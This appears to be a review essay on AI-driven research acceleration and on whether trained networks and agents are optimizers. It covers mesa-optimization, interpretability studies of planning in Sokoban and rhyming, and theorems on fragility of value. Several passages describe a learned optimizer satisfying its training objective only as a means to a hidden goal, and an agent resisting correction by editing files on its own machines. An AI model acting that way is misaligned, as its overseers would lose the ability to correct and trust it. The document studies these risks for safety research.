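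The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew the strongest conclusions from METR's work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, about what would result if AI accounted for 80% of a doubling (2 to the power 0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave this under a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

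Their methods differ in how much they depend on feedback. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, gives July or September 2027. An exponential curve fitted to employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, which includes feedback, gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration today, and a later date when they also require the acceleration to have been 1.2-fold in May. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends on the recent rate continuing and on the index tracking the skills that research requires, but it doesn't need *k* to be above 1.

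In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that benchmarks track those skills. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario or METR's benchmark trend implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks with answers a computer can mark. This objection is strong against forecasts of what AI can do alone but weaker against METR's doubling, because AI can speed up human researchers without completing long tasks by itself, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic.

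Hardware could also hold such progress back. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This helps Yudkowsky's case, since an AI can improve an algorithm without waiting for a new chip factory. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so a limited supply could keep *k* down even if AI had many good ideas.

None of these measurements gives a value for *k*. If the benchmark index rises by a fixed amount each time ability doubles, a steady rise means ability is growing exponentially, and a faster rise could mean that *k* is above 1. It could also mean that *c* went up, perhaps because a company hired more researchers or organised them better. If the index is instead proportional to ability, any positive *k* would make it speed up. The 2026 evidence supports Yudkowsky's claim that AI would feed back into its own development, and at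 Anthropic the effect already seems large. It is still unclear whether each round of feedback will be stronger than the last. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it said it was not confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

### How much a head start is worth

The exponent also affects Hanson's question about who benefits. Suppose two developers follow the same curve, one half a year ahead. If *k* is 1, the leader is always about 5% more capable. If *k* is 1.5, the leader is also about 5% more capable at first, but when it reaches 40,000, shortly before the formula breaks down, the follower is at about 1,100. A small head start could then be decisive, provided the follower can't copy the leader's improvements in time.

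Companies keep some improvements to themselves, much like Hanson's imaginary UberTool. METR's estimate of 1.9 includes Anthropic models that the public had not seen, and it was about 1.7 without the newest of these. Anthropic said it had redacted the report partly to avoid helping other developers move faster.

Rivals have still caught up quickly. Xataka reports that in August the research firm SemiAnalysis no longer counted DeepMind among the leading laboratories, and by November Google's new models were near the top of the benchmarks again. Hanson would expect this if ideas leak between companies. But Google also designs its own chips and planned to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, so it may have caught up without using many of other companies' ideas.

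## Are today's AI systems optimizers?

People who worry about advanced AI tend to expect an optimizer to resist correction, because a system that compensates for disturbances may also compensate for our attempts to change it. They also expect tests to miss dangerous behaviour, because an optimizer can reach states that nobody tested. Both conclusions require assumptions beyond the system being an optimizer.

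A thermostat works against us if we try to cool a room by opening a window. But it accepts a new setting on the dial and doesn't stop us from unplugging it. Flint's square-root program likewise corrects a disturbed estimate but accepts a new target. A system will resist a correction only if the correction would keep it from something it steers toward, if it can detect or predict the correction, and if it can prevent or undo it. A chess program is a very strong optimizer, but it can't affect anything except the board. An AI agent that can edit files on the computers that run it could meet all three conditions.

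The worry about tests applies to any system in unfamiliar conditions, even one that optimizes nothing, but an optimizer may be more dangerous there because it can still be competent. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine a program rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to head for doors or for anything red, and we couldn't tell which by testing it in those mazes. If we then move it to mazes with blue doors and other red objects, it may navigate expertly to the wrong things. This inference assumes that the tests don't reveal which goal the program learned and that its skill carries over to the new mazes better than its goal does.

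### The training process, the network and the agent

"AI system" can refer to the process that trains a neural network, to the trained network, or to software that runs the network as an agent with tools.

Training is easy to classify as an optimization process. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers usually set the weights by gradient descent, the method Flint's program uses to find the square root of two. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so training is a cumulative search. It can also start from many different random weights and still reach ones that work well.

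After training, a language model's weights normally stay fixed. The model takes in some text and calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Each such calculation is called a *forward pass*, and most of the disagreement is about whether any optimization happens inside it.

An agent runs many forward passes in a loop. For example, a coding agent writes a program, runs tests, reads the error messages, and rewrites the lines that failed while keeping the ones that worked. This is cumulative search regardless of what happens inside the network. If someone deletes one of the files, a capable agent will notice and write it again, so the agent and its files also form an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

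Dovetail's glossary page *Optimizer* suggests finding the part of a system responsible for optimization by comparing two versions that differ only in one region. If one version optimizes and the other doesn't, that is good evidence that the region is an optimizer. If we replace the coding agent's weights with random numbers, it produces gibberish. If we disconnect its tools instead, the network may write a plausible program but never find the bug in it. By this comparison, both the network and the tools contribute to the optimization, so testing the network alone may tell us little about the agent.

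### Internal search

Hubinger and colleagues proposed a strict definition for the trained network, based on *internal search*. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on which algorithm the system runs, so one network could be an optimizer while another with identical behaviour is not. A bottle cap keeps water in without running any algorithm, so it isn't an optimizer by this definition either.

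Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer*. A network it produces that does its own internal search is a *mesa-optimizer* (from the Greek for "below"). The two can have different objectives. They compare this to natural selection, though only as an analogy. Selection favoured people whose genes spread, but people care about other things, and some decide not to have children. They are particularly concerned about a mesa-optimizer that understands the training objective and satisfies it as a means to some other end. Such a network would do well in training as long as that served its own objective.

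They assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. That matters because the danger they have in mind comes from a system that pushes steadily toward a harmful goal, whether or not it uses search.

Abram Demski, another AI researcher, objected to the definition on these grounds in *Selection vs Control*. He distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A *selection* process can try any of the options, get feedback on each, and output the best one it found. Its failed attempts only use up time. A *control* process gets only one path through the world, and each action changes what it can do next. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which must keep adjusting its course and can't fly the same mission twice. To measure how small a target the missile hit, we have to imagine the paths it didn't take, so its score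 depends on the baseline we choose.

A missile that steers by a fixed formula, without comparing plans, has no objective by the 2019 definition, even if it tracks its target with a simple model of the world. The definition excludes plants for the same reason. Demski thinks a powerful controller could be badly misaligned without ever searching, although it wouldn't plan a betrayal in advance.

A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well and can't take back a move, but it chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. Demski says using search this way is the best way we know to build very powerful controllers. But the search can only be as good as the program's model of the world. As one reader pointed out, a system with a false model could search thoroughly and achieve nothing outside itself. Internal search is therefore not sufficient for convergence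 in Flint's sense, nor is it necessary, since a missile can converge without it.

### Working it out or relying on training

Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* makes a related distinction. *Direct optimization* works out a good answer to each new problem when it comes up. *Amortised optimization* learns from many solved problems how to go straight from a problem to an answer. The learning takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little.

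A commuter who compares the travel times for the bridge, the tunnel and the ferry every morning is optimizing directly. Another commuter may have learned over the years that the tunnel is better when it rains, and take it without comparing routes. Both do well on an ordinary day. If the tunnel closes for the first time, the first commuter picks another route as soon as the listed travel times show the closure, while the second may still drive to the tunnel.

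According to Conjecture, an amortised system will mostly behave in ways that resemble its training, whereas a direct optimizer with enough computing power can do something completely unlike anything it has done before. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while one that relies on learned responses must be trained on millions of games. Many systems combine both methods. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used learned judgments to choose which moves to search.

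Conjecture doubted that powerful direct optimizers would form inside a single forward pass, because a pass has a fixed number of steps and most networks can't loop back. But a language model can write down an intermediate result and read it again on the next pass. An agent with notes, tools and hours to work can therefore do far more direct optimization than a single pass of its network.

The distinction also matters for what a trained system pursues. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a program trained by reinforcement learning need not aim for reward. During training, reward is a number that the algorithm uses to adjust the weights. This strengthens whatever calculations came before the reward, and those calculations need not represent reward at all. A cleaning robot could end up steering toward clean floors, the sound of a full dustbin, or nothing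 we could easily name. Conjecture agrees about amortised systems but says that a planner that scores its options by reward does aim for reward.

Turner's argument leaves open the possibility that a network could learn to pursue reward. If a network learns to represent how its reward is calculated and acts to raise that reward, training will strengthen that behaviour too. Experiments are needed to find out what a particular network has learned.

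### A network that plans in Sokoban

The clearest evidence of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves, without being given a planning procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It keeps a separate set of numbers for every square on the board. The team trained simple formulas (*linear probes*) to predict from these numbers whether a box would later leave a square, and in which direction. The same formulas were far less accurate when given only the board.

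Bush and colleagues edited the plan to test whether the network uses it, since being able to read a plan doesn't prove that. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and added numbers to the network's activations that marked the short route as unused and the first step of the long one as planned. The network then solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer they edited. Similar edits to the planned route of a box worked 56% to 81% of the time. Edits with random probes worked at most about a third of the time on average.

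The plan also improves with time. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the plan they could read predicted its later moves more accurately. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found that such a network sometimes moves the player in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute. They could read its plans about 50 moves ahead.

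In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure. The network starts pieces of path at the boxes and at the targets and extends them square by square until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another can replace it. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

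To check this, the team repeatedly erased what the network had stored from earlier moves. Erasing this from the 59 channels that seemed to hold paths lowered the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%. The team also multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

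Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that there are mesa-optimizers that act in an environment. The search part of this claim is convincing, because the network builds several candidate paths, drops the ones that fail and acts on the one that wins. It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every move, but the strength of a path in the network doesn't depend on its length. Short paths usually win because they connect first. The researchers could exploit this to make the network take the longer of two paths. This supports Turner's point, because training on a reward that penalised long routes produced a network that usually takes short ones without representing the penalty.

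The network is also well suited to search because it can loop, though Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a network without loops too. Its layout also matches the board square for square, whereas a language model has no such map of its problem.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one token at a time, so a rhyming couplet is a simple test of whether they prepare for later words. A model could write the second line freely and look for a rhyme when it reaches the end, or choose the rhyme first and write toward it.

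Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported the second pattern in 2025, in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the line break, patterns of activity that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared, and the model then wrote a second line that ended in "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it to fit. They also inserted the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. However, they found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

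Later studies tried to find the same thing in models that anyone can download.

| Study | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters | Changing activity at the end of the first line changes the rhyme and the words before it |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion in the rhyme tests | Models prepare the rhyme but adapt little of the line to it |
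| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion | Only Gemma-3-27B uses a plan stored at the line break |
| Jacopin | Four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion | No sign of a plan at the line break |

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) measured the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added that difference to the model's activity at a single token. When they steered one model from "-ing" toward "-ight", a second line that had ended in "will sing" instead ended in "bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model complete the rest. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line must already have been leading toward that rhyme. They conclude that even models with a billion parameters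 plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if something inside it causes it both to write a later word and to prepare the context for that word. The largest model they analysed this way, with 14 billion parameters, passed a short test. When asked to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records, it wrote "an" because it was already representing "accountant". Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters always wrote "a" in such sentences.

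In couplets, they could steer the larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the steered model was just as likely to reach that rhyme from its original line as from the line it wrote while steered, so the new line did little to prepare for the rhyme. The two teams measured different things, since Maar and colleagues counted any tendency of a line to lead toward its rhyme. Strong steering toward a rhyme could also hide a small contribution from the words before it, so the teams' results may conflict less than their conclusions.

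Information about a coming rhyme can be present in a model without affecting what it writes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest model of each family. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time, although the estimate comes from only five pairs of poems. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

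In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried Anthropic's kind of intervention on much smaller models. Inserting a word's pattern at the line break made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends, not as a refutation.

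These experiments show that some language models represent a word before they write it and adjust earlier words to fit, which is a kind of control. The evidence for internal search is much weaker. "Rabbit" and "habit" being active at once suggests a choice between candidates, but nobody has shown that the model scores them against an objective. The models tested are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning grows with model size, and they suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage it, because a model must then continue from its own earlier words.

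### What reaching many goals implies

We can ask what a network must contain to behave as it does, without looking inside it. In *General agents need world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover that model.

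Suppose pressing a lever opens a door some of the time, and we want to know how often the agent "thinks" it does. We let the agent choose between two goals for the next ten presses, that the door opens at most six times or that it opens more than six times, and its first move shows which it chose. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. We then repeat this with other numbers. If the agent prefers "more than six" to "at most six" but "at most seven" to "more than seven", the door must open between about 65% and 74% of the time. With a thousand presses, if its preference switches at 700, the range narrows to about 69.9% to 70.0%. If the agent sometimes chooses badly, the estimate is less precise, but using goals with more presses still narrows it.

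The proof assumes that the agent can observe the state of its environment, that the environment's rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also requires the agent to succeed at many goals. An agent with only immediate goals can pursue them without knowing how likely each outcome is.

The theorem weakens the idea that a very general agent could rely on habits that contain no knowledge of consequences. It doesn't show that the agent searches, because learned responses could contain the same information, or that the agent has a goal of its own, because the experimenter supplies the goals. But such an agent has enough information to predict how some corrections would affect its chances of success, which matters when people try to correct it.

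### Beyond the training levels

Bush and colleagues give examples of the Sokoban network planning in situations that were absent from its training, including levels with extra boxes and targets and levels where walls appear and disappear. The 40-by-40 board is a more extreme case, but there the researchers helped the network by strengthening the weights that extend paths.

The network had not visited these states before, but they were not a new kind of state, because every level is made of the same walls, boxes and targets. This fits Conjecture's distinction. Search can take a system beyond its training examples, but the Sokoban network searches using rules it learned in training about how boxes move.

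For safety testing, this means that the levels a system has solved are a poor guide to which others it could solve, and knowing its procedure helps more. Because this network extends paths square by square, we can expect it to cope with many unfamiliar layouts, but we have no reason to expect it to solve levels with a new kind of object, such as a box that the player can pull.

### What theory assumes about optimizers

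*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if a very powerful AI had values slightly different from ours. The paper defines an optimizer by how it changes the probabilities of states of the world. An optimizer with no power leaves them unchanged. More power never lowers the expected value of the target, and as power grows without limit, the world almost certainly ends up close to the best state by that target.

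One example is the *Boltzmann optimizer*. If *p*(x) is the starting probability of a state, *g*(x) its value to the AI, and *k* the optimizing power, then the new probability is proportional to

p(x) × e^(k·g(x))

Cross and colleagues illustrate it with four states, each with a starting probability. At a power of 1, the two better states become more likely and the two worse ones less likely. At a power of 10, only the best state becomes more likely.

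They also describe an AI that controls two railway switches. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The AI gives the first three the same values but gives the crash a value of 1. We can put these numbers into the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the crash starts with a probability of 1% and each of the other settings with 33%.

| Optimizing power | Chance of a crash | Expected value to people |
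|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Up to a point, a more powerful AI serves people better, because as its power increases, the chance of the two slow settings falls faster than the chance of a crash rises. Tests run only at low power would show steady improvement. The worry about tests is justified here because the AI steers toward the one state it misjudges.

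Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, even one misjudged state can be enough to cause disaster. For example, a railway with 20 switches has about a million settings. If the AI misjudged one of them and we checked its values on a thousand at random, we would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the error. Cross and colleagues also find that when the world varies continuously, harmful value functions can pass the test however strict it is.

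These theorems show that such value functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. By definition, an optimizer must get arbitrarily close to the best state as its power grows. The flipping procedure in the 100-digit world fails this requirement on a misleading landscape because it gets stuck at the wrong string however long it runs. But a device that jumps straight to the best state counts as an optimizer even though it does no search.

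Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization, such as Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. On the railway, a quantilizer that used the AI's values and picked from the top 34% would crash about 3% of the time, and the expected value to people would be 0.87. That is higher than the expected value in any row of the table, but it depends on crashes being rare to begin with.

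To apply any of this to a real network, we would need to know its value function. In the Sokoban network, part of the preference for short routes comes from how quickly paths grow, so no single number inside it gives the value of a state. If we tried to infer a value function from the network's choices instead, several could fit every choice on the levels we have tried and still predict different choices on a new level.
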